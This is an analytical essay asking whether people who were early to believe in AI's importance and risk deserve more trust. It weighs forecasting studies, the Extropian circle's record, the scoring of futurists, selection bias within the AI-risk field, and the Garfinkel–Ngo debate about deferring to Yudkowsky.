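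For their data on professional forecasters, Denrell and Fang used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which roughly 50 people predicted inflation, interest rates and similar figures. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. The economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

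One example is Sung Won Sohn, then the chief executive of a financial company. He visited a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, decided that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. Other economists expected inflation to fall, but Sohn was right. He finished first in the *Wall Street Journal*'s ranking of forecasters, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

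In the laboratory experiments, too, personality seemed to lead people to make wild predictions, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with *Harvard Business Review*. The magazine's summary adds that others remember people for wild bets that pay off, but people who make wild bets are on average the worst predictors.

The survey covers only three years and a few dozen people, and its most striking comparison is between one man and everyone else. Daily Speculations, a finance blog, gives the correlation between economists' success with extreme forecasts and their average error as 0.53. That accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in error, so many people who called an extreme event could still have been fairly accurate otherwise. A further objection on the blog is that the link is close to automatic, since anyone who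 often strays far from the average forecast will usually be wrong. This is true, but it supports Denrell and Fang as much as it undermines them, because their point is that observers see the correct extreme calls and forget how often the same people strayed from the average. The objection does mean that the survey can't be used to distinguish economists who understood less from economists who understood as much and took bigger risks.

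Denrell says he and Fang chose these forecasts because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But the economists may have had a reason to be bold, since finishing first made headlines for Sohn and finishing 20th would not have. If so, some of the bad forecasts came from ambition, and the same person might make more cautious forecasts in private.

In the interview, Denrell concludes that even two successful bold predictions are "more likely a fluke", and that such predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a success that was probably a fluke can still be evidence of good judgment. In the first version of the invented example, most of the 29 early believers were not good judges, so any one of them was probably just lucky. Their early call was still strong evidence of good judgment, because it raised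 the chance that they were good judges sevenfold. To show that an early call counts for nothing, or counts against the person who made it, one has to show that poor judges make such calls at least as often as good ones do.

### Asking for forecasts only after the event

One problem is that people often check forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone wants to know whether the forecast was any good, though nobody asks on an ordinary day. Forecasters who expect to face questions only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate the chance of one, because a correct warning will improve their reputation and a false alarm won't hurt it.

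*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the distortion with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast, a large bias given that most outcomes fell between −1 and 1. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the better forecaster. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

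Honest forecasters can face severe pressure. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015. Predicting disaster every month would have protected a scientist from that conviction, but the predictions would have been useless to the city.

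The same thing happens when people give probabilities. Statisticians often use the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose three people judge ten striking ideas about the future, of which one comes true. An enthusiast gives each idea a 90% chance, an open-minded person gives each 10%, and a dismissive person gives each 0.1%.

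| Forecaster | Probability given to each idea | Penalty on the idea that came true | Total penalty on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 0.1 | 20.8 |
| Open-minded | 10% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Dismissive | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The enthusiast does far better than the others on the one idea that came true, but the open-minded person does far better across all ten. If AI is the idea that came true, people who now ask who saw it coming are judging by the third column. The dismissive person does badly on both measures, which fits Matthews's view that he was wrong to dismiss the idea in 2015. The open-minded person, who is the best forecaster in the table, thought AI would probably not amount to much but took it seriously anyway.

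Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. For an early believer, this means collecting all of the person's confident predictions of dramatic events and counting how many came true. In the inflation model, only 18% of the excitable forecaster's predictions of an extreme year come true, so this method immediately shows that the forecaster is unreliable.

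### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from people who commented on politics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Keohane reports that Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 forecasts and found that the experts as a group did about as well as chance. The experts most in demand made bolder predictions and were less accurate.

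A minority did somewhat better than chance. According to Slate Star Codex, an earlier blog of Scott Alexander's, Tetlock's most famous distinction came from his search for what set them apart. He borrowed it from an old line about the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs confidently explain most events with a single theory, while foxes combine ideas from several sources and qualify their predictions. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialities, where they could draw most on their theory.

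Hedgehogs tend to be overrepresented among people who are early to a neglected idea, since few others will spend ten or twenty years on something their colleagues consider silly. A list of early believers in almost anything will therefore probably contain more hedgehogs than a random group of equally intelligent people. If Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs forecast worse than foxes carries over, their forecasts on other questions will be worse on average than the list suggests. It may not carry over fully, because Tetlock's experts answered many questions about familiar things such as elections and wars, where base rates help and a single grand theory often misleads. Whether a new technology will transform the world is one question with no clear base rate, and a person who has studied it for twenty years may know more about it than a fox who has read a few articles.

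### Pioneers and the evidence

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel applied similar reasoning to Yudkowsky, the best-known early believer. Yudkowsky had recently written that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this estimate because of who held it. He collected older predictions that he thought showed a tendency to be dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making a sudden leap with very little computing power, whereas progress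 since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also put the chance that he would need to correct something at about 50%. By Lerch and colleagues' standard, his list is as one-sided as a list of successes would be, because he selected cases by how they turned out. It still shows that Yudkowsky had made confident predictions of imminent, world-changing technology before and that at least two of them failed, which a list of successes would leave out.

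After a long public discussion of the post, Garfinkel made a more general argument about pioneers. One way to be first with an idea is to be overconfident and run ahead of the evidence. Such a person will reach a true conclusion before careful people do, but will also reach false ones first. Pioneers may also want their theories to be true and important, and they have had less opportunity to show open-mindedness than sceptics who were persuaded. Garfinkel cited Karnofsky as someone whose public change of mind should count in favour of his later judgment.

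He offered two comparisons. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the best person to ask now whether it is true. Likewise, the physicist who first proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of it if he were still alive. In both cases the pioneer noticed a possibility that others had wrongly ignored, but people who came later may have weighed it better.

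The comparisons with many worlds and the origin of Covid-19 fit the claim that AI will cause human extinction, because all three are still disputed, and on that claim Garfinkel's point is hard to answer. They fit less well with the claim that AI would matter enormously, since events have gone a long way toward settling it. If documents emerged proving that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, someone who had championed that theory from the start would look considerably better, although they might still have been reckless to believe it when they did.

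Garfinkel thought that, other things being equal, people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, mainly because they have spent longer on the subject than anyone else. Other evidence about a pioneer's judgment can outweigh this reason for deference, and he thought Yudkowsky's failed predictions at least cancelled it out.

Richard Ngo disagreed strongly. He argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that people who do it will have mixed records. He said most people whose records look clean have never made a big claim, often because they could not have produced the early insights themselves. He also thought hindsight makes those insights look easy, so readers underestimate how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's place. On this view, a method that subtracts points for every bad idea will favour people who say little.

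Ngo is right that silence is no evidence of accuracy. But if originality requires making many claims that fail, the successful claims are weaker evidence of good judgment, because some would have come true by chance. A person who makes ten independent bold claims, each with a one in ten chance of being true, has a 65% chance of being right about at least one. Defending a pioneer's failures by pointing out how many risks he took therefore also weakens the evidence from his successes. They keep their full weight only if he was right more often than someone making equally bold claims at random would have been, or if his successes were on harder questions.

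Garfinkel replied that Ngo had shown Yudkowsky to be an unusually innovative thinker, but that whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. Inventiveness helps a person find ideas that others should examine. Estimating whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 99% requires calibration, meaning that the things a person calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and someone can be brilliant at finding ideas but poorly calibrated. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is worth having, because missing a real fire would be so much worse, but nobody would use it to estimate how often houses burn down. Ngo himself thought that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

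### When the forecasting result applies to AI

Denrell and Fang's finding comes from a setting that differs in an important way from the early debate about AI. The economists in the survey were all forecasting the same figures at the same time, with much the same data. Their average prediction reflected a lot of knowledge, so anyone who strayed far from it needed a very good reason. In 2007 most computer scientists had no forecast about catastrophic AI, and Karnofsky found no hidden counterarguments behind their silence. Early believers therefore often had no expert analysis to reject, unlike someone who disagrees with fifty economists.

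This makes it less likely that early believers were just excitable. But it also weakens the evidence for their good judgment, because if most people never considered the question, those who did may have differed mainly in what they happened to read or whom they knew. A student who came across a mailing list about superintelligence in 2003 was far more likely to be early than an equally able student who did not. In the invented example, chance exposure pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1, where an early call is no evidence of either good or bad judgment.

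The strength of the claim also matters. Denrell and Fang studied people who forecast an extreme outcome outright, so their *Wall Street Journal* data don't count against someone who gave a 10% chance to an outcome that others had ruled out. The people Matthews met in 2015 made milder claims, and they resemble the open-minded person in the table more than the enthusiast. Denrell and Fang's finding applies much more directly to people who announced that the transformation was nearly certain and close, and most of all to those who had said similar things about other technologies.

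Denrell also distinguishes tasks that depend on skill, such as running the Olympic 100 metres, from tasks dominated by luck, such as trading, where a mediocre performer can have a spectacular year. He thinks that people who judged Elvis or the Beatles unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what they knew, and that anyone who had predicted their full success would have been "correct with an unfounded prediction". Some AI sceptics may have been sensible in the same way, because AI's early success depended on things that hardly anyone could have known in 2007, such as how much neural networks would improve with more computing power.

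A few early predictions about AI were specific enough to reduce the role of luck. For example, Dario Amodei's forecast about scaling up language models could have failed with each new generation of models. These were repeated tests of one hypothesis, so they are better evidence of his understanding of language models than of his judgment in general. But his forecast is closer to Maher's run of coin tosses than a prediction that AI will someday be important. That prediction took decades to confirm, and almost no delay could have disproved it.

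None of these conditions helps evaluate early predictions that AI will end in catastrophe, because those predictions have not yet proved correct. It is too early to apply Denrell's warning about correct extreme forecasts to people who predicted catastrophe, or to credit them with being right.

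## Who gets counted as early, and who is forgotten

If AI had stalled, Matthews would have had little reason to write about the people he met in 2015, and few outsiders would know their names. People usually look for early believers after an idea has succeeded, so they rarely meet the early believers in ideas that failed. This is survivorship bias. Hines (2009), a professional futurist, observes in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one right by chance. That person will then often complain that nobody listened, without mentioning the dozens of other predictions.

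### Two hundred small groups

Groups can also be right by chance. Suppose 200 small groups each devote themselves to one neglected idea, such as cheap fusion power or a drug that stops ageing. None has any special insight, but each idea has a 2% chance of coming true. On average, four groups will be right. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one group is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

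Each of the four groups could tell a true and moving story of working for years without recognition while experts laughed, and could support it with old newsletters. The other 196 groups have old newsletters too, but journalists don't ask to see them.

Many groups back more than one idea, so counting the groups isn't enough. If the 200 groups each backed ten ideas with the same 2% chance of being right, about 37 groups would be right about at least one, and each of those could present that idea as what it had always stood for.

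The remedy is to settle who is in the group and what they predicted before looking at the outcomes. In drug trials, researchers enrol patients before anyone knows who will recover, and they account for those who drop out. For early belief in AI, this means finding documents from the time that record who expected what, then tracking everyone from that point on, including the people who are now forgotten.

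### What the Extropians expected

The Extropians are a good test case because several early believers came from their circle and they left so much in writing. They were libertarians who also wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, a view called transhumanism. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Dai and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. Reading the archive of their online forum, he was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk they had already covered in 1996.

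A list of prominent Extropians would be biased, since people become prominent partly by being right. A better list comes from the group's magazine, *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More founded and edited. The fifteenth issue, from 1995, included a feature called "Future Forecasts". Reboil's *Extropy*, which lists the magazine's articles with their authors and issue numbers, credits the feature to seven people: Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030 (a futurist's adopted name), Mark Miller, More himself and Nick Szabo. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom is among them, as one would hope of a list that wasn't chosen for present-day fame.

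The seven gave their best estimates of when certain technologies would arrive, and Tabarrok later checked them. The technologies included indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", which would consume asteroids to make more of themselves. Neither exists in October 2026. By 1998, three years after the estimates, Max More sounded warier. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes and answers a message from that year in which More complained that a reporter had misrepresented him. He said he had only declined to predict when a major breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on advances whose timing nobody could predict. That was probably the wiser position, though giving no date also left him little chance of being wrong.

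The seven forecasts cover only some of the circle's beliefs. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to be immortal, upload their minds into computers and privatise the oceans. That article and the magazine's table of contents show what the group was enthusiastic about before anyone knew how those ideas would turn out.

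| Idea | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Digital cash | Bitcoin and many later currencies trade worldwide |
| Neural networks | The leading AI systems use them |
| "Idea futures" (betting markets on disputed questions) | Prediction markets operate on a large scale |
| Smart contracts (agreements that software enforces) | In use alongside digital currencies |
| Cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) | Companies freeze people; nobody has revived one |
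| Uploading a human mind into a computer | Nobody has done it |
| Molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that build things atom by atom) | No general-purpose machine of this kind exists |
| Indefinite lifespans | Nobody has achieved them |
| Colonies on the ocean | No lasting colony exists |
| Settlements in space | Crews visit space stations; nobody has settled |

Four out of ten is a remarkable score for ideas this strange, but the successes weren't independent. All four depend on cheap, well-connected computers, so they are closer to one large success than to four. The failures all required mastering bodies, materials or inhospitable places. If the successes had been independent and each idea had had a 2% chance, which is an invented figure, four or more would have come true only about once in 33,000 tries.

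The table is also generous in crediting *Extropy* for explaining neural networks over several issues, which isn't the same as predicting that they would transform the economy. It is harsh in counting predictions as failures when most of them could still come true. The score depends on which ten rows were chosen, and adding *Extropy*'s two articles on wormholes would lower it.

### Digital cash

Digital cash is the Extropians' best success apart from AI. The programmer Hal Finney argued early on that electronic money would matter for privacy. According to *Digital Cash*, the others came to share his concern and began to ask whether electronic money could also reform the monetary system. The issue of *Extropy* that carried the seven forecasts was largely about digital cash. In it, Mark Grant anticipated a struggle with law enforcement and national governments over anonymous money, as *Introduction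 to Digital Cash* (2009) recounts. Governments and users of digital currencies have fought over this ever since. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *How extropian quest for digital cash secured our trips to the stars*, the Extropians also considered digital cash key to building a free and prosperous world, which they expected to lead to space colonies that do not yet exist.

Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction from Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator. In a passage that Roots of Progress published, More says that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, but nobody has established this. Tabarrok says only that Finney, Szabo and Dai are the likely candidates, and other people have proposed candidates from outside the circle.

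If More is right, the success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because the Extropians built what they had predicted. That took skill and persistence, but not necessarily skill at forecasting. The same caution applies to early believers in AI who went on to found or fund AI companies.

Roots of Progress is also much less flattering about the group, saying it disbanded without directly accomplishing much. Both verdicts can be right, because the group's members accomplished a lot elsewhere, and More naturally counts the members who did well.

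This circle's record is mostly evidence about whether AI would matter, because its members disagreed about whether AI would be dangerous. In 1995 they were telling people to stop fretting about the future. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, an account of a recent debate among several veterans, describes Yudkowsky as still seeing advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the existential risk of *not* building it. These people had read the same mailing list in the same years, so a reader can't choose between them on the basis of who was early.

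Even this test is flawed, because the Extropians are worth examining partly because some of them became famous, which means the choice of group already depends on outcomes. A better test would score every futurist club, magazine and mailing list of the early 1990s, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Scoring the futurists

Karnofsky faced a broader version of this question after he began arguing that AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against looking only at those famous for getting some big things right. Karnofsky therefore looked for people who had thought hard about the future but were famous for something else. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked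 the firm Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction.

Arb's researchers collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had written. They searched the files by hand and with software for predictions, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds they found. They also rated how hard each prediction had been, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something prescient with no trend to go on. Nearly all the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead.

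About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, and roughly 35% of Heinlein's. Asimov's successes impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov wrote that people in 2014 would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, in a separate source, that medicine would have conquered it, so one of these predictions had to be right. Karnofsky called the three writers' record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and concluded that the track record of futurists looked fine.

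The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He checked the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to assess, and found that all had poor records. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score. Luu found that most of these people applied a few big ideas to everything, knew each subject only superficially and rarely examined their past mistakes.

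Luu then looked for better forecasters to compare them with. He gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and was impressed by Bill Gates and the early leaders of Microsoft. He thought most of them succeeded because they knew their subjects deeply. But he acknowledges that he picked them because he remembered them doing well, so this half of his study has the selection bias that the first half avoided. Many engineers with equally deep knowledge may have made bad predictions that Luu had no reason to remember.

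Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they chose different people. A person can become a well-known futurist by being bold and quotable, while a novelist doesn't need to make his nonfiction startling. Karnofsky's choice is imperfect too. One reader suggested that writers whose imagined futures came to look ridiculous would have dropped out of the top three, leaving a group somewhat better than average at foresight.

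How strictly predictions are graded matters at least as much, as Kurzweil's scores show. An admirer, Peter Diamandis, credited him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and arrived at 7%. Volunteers have also graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 assessors made 3,078 judgments of 105 predictions and rated more than half strongly wrong, a considerably worse result than for 2009. A commenter on the assessment pointed out that several of his software predictions, such as glasses that display captions of live speech, came true, but years late. Someone who counts those as correct will rate Kurzweil much higher than someone who insists on the date.

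Even careful scorers disagree about what a prediction meant. Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar net under an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's scorers first marked this correct, then downgraded it to ambiguous after a reader objected. Difficulty also matters. Caplan got his perfect score largely by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets. Karnofsky's appendix cites two other studies that reported accuracy of 76% and 37%, figures that mean little unless you know how hard the predictions were.

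A 2002 assessment described by Open Philanthropy avoided some of these problems because the forecasters had fixed the list themselves, so nobody could drop an embarrassing entry. The list was the 100 technology predictions in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000*. Eight experts with varied scientific backgrounds independently rated each prediction on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and the researcher averaged the ratings. Something similar would be possible for early believers in AI if somebody extracted every dated claim they made and gave the list to assessors with no stake in the result.

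These scores matter for the 200 groups because they suggest how often bold ideas about the future come true. If 3 to 10% do, a vindicated group is fairly unusual, though not rare, but if 50% do, being right once hardly distinguishes anyone. Karnofsky's favourable verdict on futurists therefore makes it more reasonable to listen to bold predictions about AI, but less remarkable that some of them succeeded. He also thinks today's AI forecasts should do better than Asimov's because people have put far more work into them. One reader guessed the opposite, arguing that people who write official-looking reports care too much about seeming respectable. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, an analysis of predictions about when AI would arrive, supports neither side. It found that predictors tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that no category of predictor stood out from the rest.

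### Who joins the field and who leaves

The forgotten people described so far believed in other ideas, but selection also happens within the subject of AI risk, because people are more likely to join the field if they already find its arguments persuasive. Suppose 1,000 capable people study the case for AI catastrophe, and 900 put the chance at 1% while 100 put it at 30%. The average is 3.9%. If 60 of the worried people take jobs in the field and only 9 of the others do, the average among those working on AI risk is about 26%. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of the field would give a figure almost seven times as high as a survey of all 1,000.

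This doesn't show that the field is wrong, because the 100 may have understood something that the 900 missed. But it does make agreement inside the field weak evidence that it is right, just as the beliefs of theologians are weak evidence that God exists. Some people add a further filter. In an online discussion of risk estimates, one participant said he mostly paid attention only to people who had shown that they could "reason seriously about weird futures", and that he knew of none who put the risk below about 10%. Another replied that a sensible person who thought the far future impossible to influence wouldn't spend time demonstrating that skill, just as he himself had never demonstrated that he could reason seriously about tax policy. He also found exceptions, such as Garfinkel, who certainly qualifies and had put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at between 0 and 1%, while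 Shlegeris had given 50%.

Defenders of the field reply that selection outside it favors skepticism. Most people find the idea of an AI takeover absurd on first hearing and never look further, and Karnofsky found that computer scientists feared looking unserious. One defender also argued that the field is old enough for an imbalance in effort to matter less. If believers have spent ten times as much effort looking for arguments, this makes a big difference when people are finding the tenth argument, but much less by the thousandth, when anyone can inspect the arguments directly. That is a good reason to read the arguments, but it doesn't make the number of believers better evidence.

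Some people who worried early are also forgotten because they changed their minds and left. Suppose 100 people worry about AI in 2005 and study it for ten years, and 60 of them conclude that the risk is small and move on to other work. A visitor to the field in 2015 would meet the 40 who stayed and might reasonably be impressed that they all still found the problem alarming, even though most of the people who did the same work had reached the opposite conclusion. The 60 would not be at the conferences, and few of them would have published an essay about why they left.

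Nobody knows how many people who were early about AI risk later changed their views. Max More is one early enthusiast whose views have shifted. Turing Church reports a conversation in which he had become more cautious about near-term progress and doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He was early, having edited a magazine that covered neural networks and superhuman minds before most people had an email address. A list of early believers that includes Yudkowsky but omits More selects for people who kept a particular opinion. It would also leave out anyone who was early, turned against the idea and was later proved wrong, and such cases would count in favour of those who stayed.

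*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes well over 100,000 messages searchable. For this circle, at least, a researcher could find everyone who wrote about dangerous AI before, say, 2000, and trace what each of them came to think. That would still miss people who read the list without posting, but it would include those who changed their minds.

### Many believers, few sources

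Several of the best-known early believers learned from one another. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Dai all took part in the Extropian circle. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes how he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was writing by 2001 about "existential risks", including the danger that nanotechnology or machine intelligence would cut short humanity's path to a transhuman future. His 2014 book drew on ideas from this circle. Karnofsky read the book, came to trust Bostrom and MIRI's staff, and steered a large foundation toward the problem. Some people who entered the field in the following years now look early in 2026.

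If ten people had each reached the same view separately, and each had been twice as likely to reach it if it was true, their agreement would multiply the odds by 2 ten times over, or 1,024. If nine of them had simply taken it from the first, it would multiply the odds by 2 once. Real cases lie in between. When *n* people hold opinions with the same correlation *r* between any two of them, averaging their opinions is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

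*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty people whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding more people with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2. With a correlation of 0.2, the 20 are equivalent to about 4.2 independent judges. The true correlation among early believers in AI risk is unknown, but it is unlikely to be low among people who share friends, reading and employers.

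People who share sources tend to share errors too. Many of the early arguments relied on a sudden jump to superintelligence, and the number of people who accepted the jump was never a measure of how well anyone had tested it. But some people in the circle disagreed. Hanson publicly disputed the jump with Yudkowsky, and his disagreement is more informative than a stranger's because he knew the arguments for it. Agreement is more informative when it comes from outside the circle. Stuart Russell came from mainstream AI research, so his agreement that there was a value alignment problem added more than another Extropian's would have, though his view may not have been fully independent, since by 2014 he too could read Bostrom.

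### Later agreement with Yudkowsky

Ngo replied to much of this when he defended Yudkowsky against Garfinkel's criticism. He argued that the AI risk community had moved toward Yudkowsky's views over time, and that this was strong evidence in his favour. If informed people who once disagreed with someone keep coming to agree with him, he probably saw something they had missed. This would also help with survivorship bias, since it concerns how people's opinions changed after Yudkowsky had stated his.

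However, the community's opinion can shift without any member changing their mind. Suppose it has 100 members, of whom 30 agree with Yudkowsky. Over several years nobody changes their mind, but 20 of the others leave and 50 newcomers join, 40 of them because they found his arguments convincing. Now 70 of 130 members agree with him, a rise from 30% to 54%. Ngo himself noticed in 2019 that newcomers could explain changes in the field's arguments, and they could also explain a change in its opinions.

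Other members may have changed their minds because Yudkowsky persuaded them. That would be some evidence for his views, since good arguments should survive scrutiny more often than bad ones, but its strength depends on how often he would have persuaded people if he had been wrong. He is an unusually compelling writer, and one reader from the Extropian days recalled deciding to keep track of him because of a single early essay. For example, with an 80% chance that the community would move toward his views if he was right and a 60% chance if he was wrong, the movement would multiply the odds that he was right by only about 1.3.

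Conversions he had no part in would count for more. Aaronson changed his mind about AI's importance because he saw what the new systems could do, which is close to an independent check on that claim. But the evidence in such cases is the systems themselves. If 50 researchers see the same language model and all become more worried, a reader who has also seen it should not count their reactions as 50 more reasons to worry. Their reactions can add something if they understood the model better than the reader did, but much less than their number suggests.

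Karnofsky falls somewhere in between. He resisted the idea for years, which shows that he was not already inclined toward it, and he searched for hidden counterarguments himself. Yet he came to rely on the thinking of Bostrom and MIRI's staff, so he did not reach the conclusion independently.

Some of the agreement may be circular. An 80,000 Hours staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, explained that their estimate of around 5% came partly from deferring "at a discount" to knowledgeable people with much higher estimates. This is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but someone who cited the 5% to show that outsiders were coming round to the higher estimates would be counting the original opinions twice.

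It also matters which of Yudkowsky's views people moved toward. The belief that AI would be enormously important has spread widely, and the evidence justified this. Christiano and Grace moved away from his position on the sudden jump. A community that raised its estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 10% would have moved toward Yudkowsky, who considers extinction virtually certain, but would still disagree with him strongly. Ngo's argument is reasonably good support for taking Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, especially for anyone who can identify people who resisted those ideas for years and then changed their minds for their own reasons.

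## Whether good judgment on one question carries over to others

Having been right about AI's importance makes early believers more credible on today's questions only if whatever made them right still helps them now. It might have been domain-specific judgment, which is accuracy on one family of questions, built up through knowledge and practice. A vet's skill at diagnosing lame horses, for example, is no reason to ask her which shares to buy. Or it might have been general judgment, a set of abilities and habits that improve accuracy on almost any question, such as looking for evidence against a favourite theory or changing a probability by the right amount in response to new evidence. Karnofsky's case for trusting early believers relies mainly on domain-specific judgment, and Matthews's on general judgment.

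Psychologists have found that general forecasting skill exists, but nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Knowledge of AI has also helped people forecast AI progress over a few years. It is much more doubtful that either the skill or the knowledge helps people estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when an expert's intuition deserves trust, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do, but results from the training school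 showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and when researchers worked out what the nurses were noticing, some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if a public clue reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experts can still develop good intuition when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose with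 a good hand, but good bets pay off more often over thousands of hands, so players can learn to recognise them.

Kahneman and Klein treat long-range political events, like the future prices of individual stocks, as effectively unpredictable. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could say how. They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure whenever their information fits together neatly, even if it is flimsy.

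Kahneman and Klein's idea of "fractionated expertise" is the most relevant to people who were early about AI risk. Professionals usually have skill at some of their tasks and little at others that look closely related. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the experts nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the skill stops, and success at the first task makes both more confident about the second.

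Applied to AI, the two conditions sort the questions roughly like this:

| Question | How regular is the environment? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to a model's training improve its test scores? | Fairly regular, with many similar experiments to learn from | Days or weeks |
| What score will the best model get on this test next year? | Moderately regular, since trends often continue | About a year |
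| When will AI replace most workers in a certain profession? | Irregular, since laws, costs and habits all matter | Years or decades |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | Unknown, since there are no past cases | Never in time to learn from it |

Early believers who went on to build AI systems have had years of practice with the questions near the top, so their hunches about those deserve respect, but readers mostly want help with the questions near the bottom.

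Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A warning about AI can instead prevent the harm it predicts. If a researcher warns of a flaw and engineers fix it in time, the warning looks like a false alarm, and someone who counts only the disasters will conclude that the researcher worries too much.

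An early believer could fairly reply that all this concerns intuition, whereas the case for AI risk rests on explicit arguments. Physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one because they had a good theory and could calculate. But an explicit argument is open for other people to check, so the reader has less need to know who was early. Deference matters most when the argument can't settle how likely its premises are and someone has to judge. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to that judgment.

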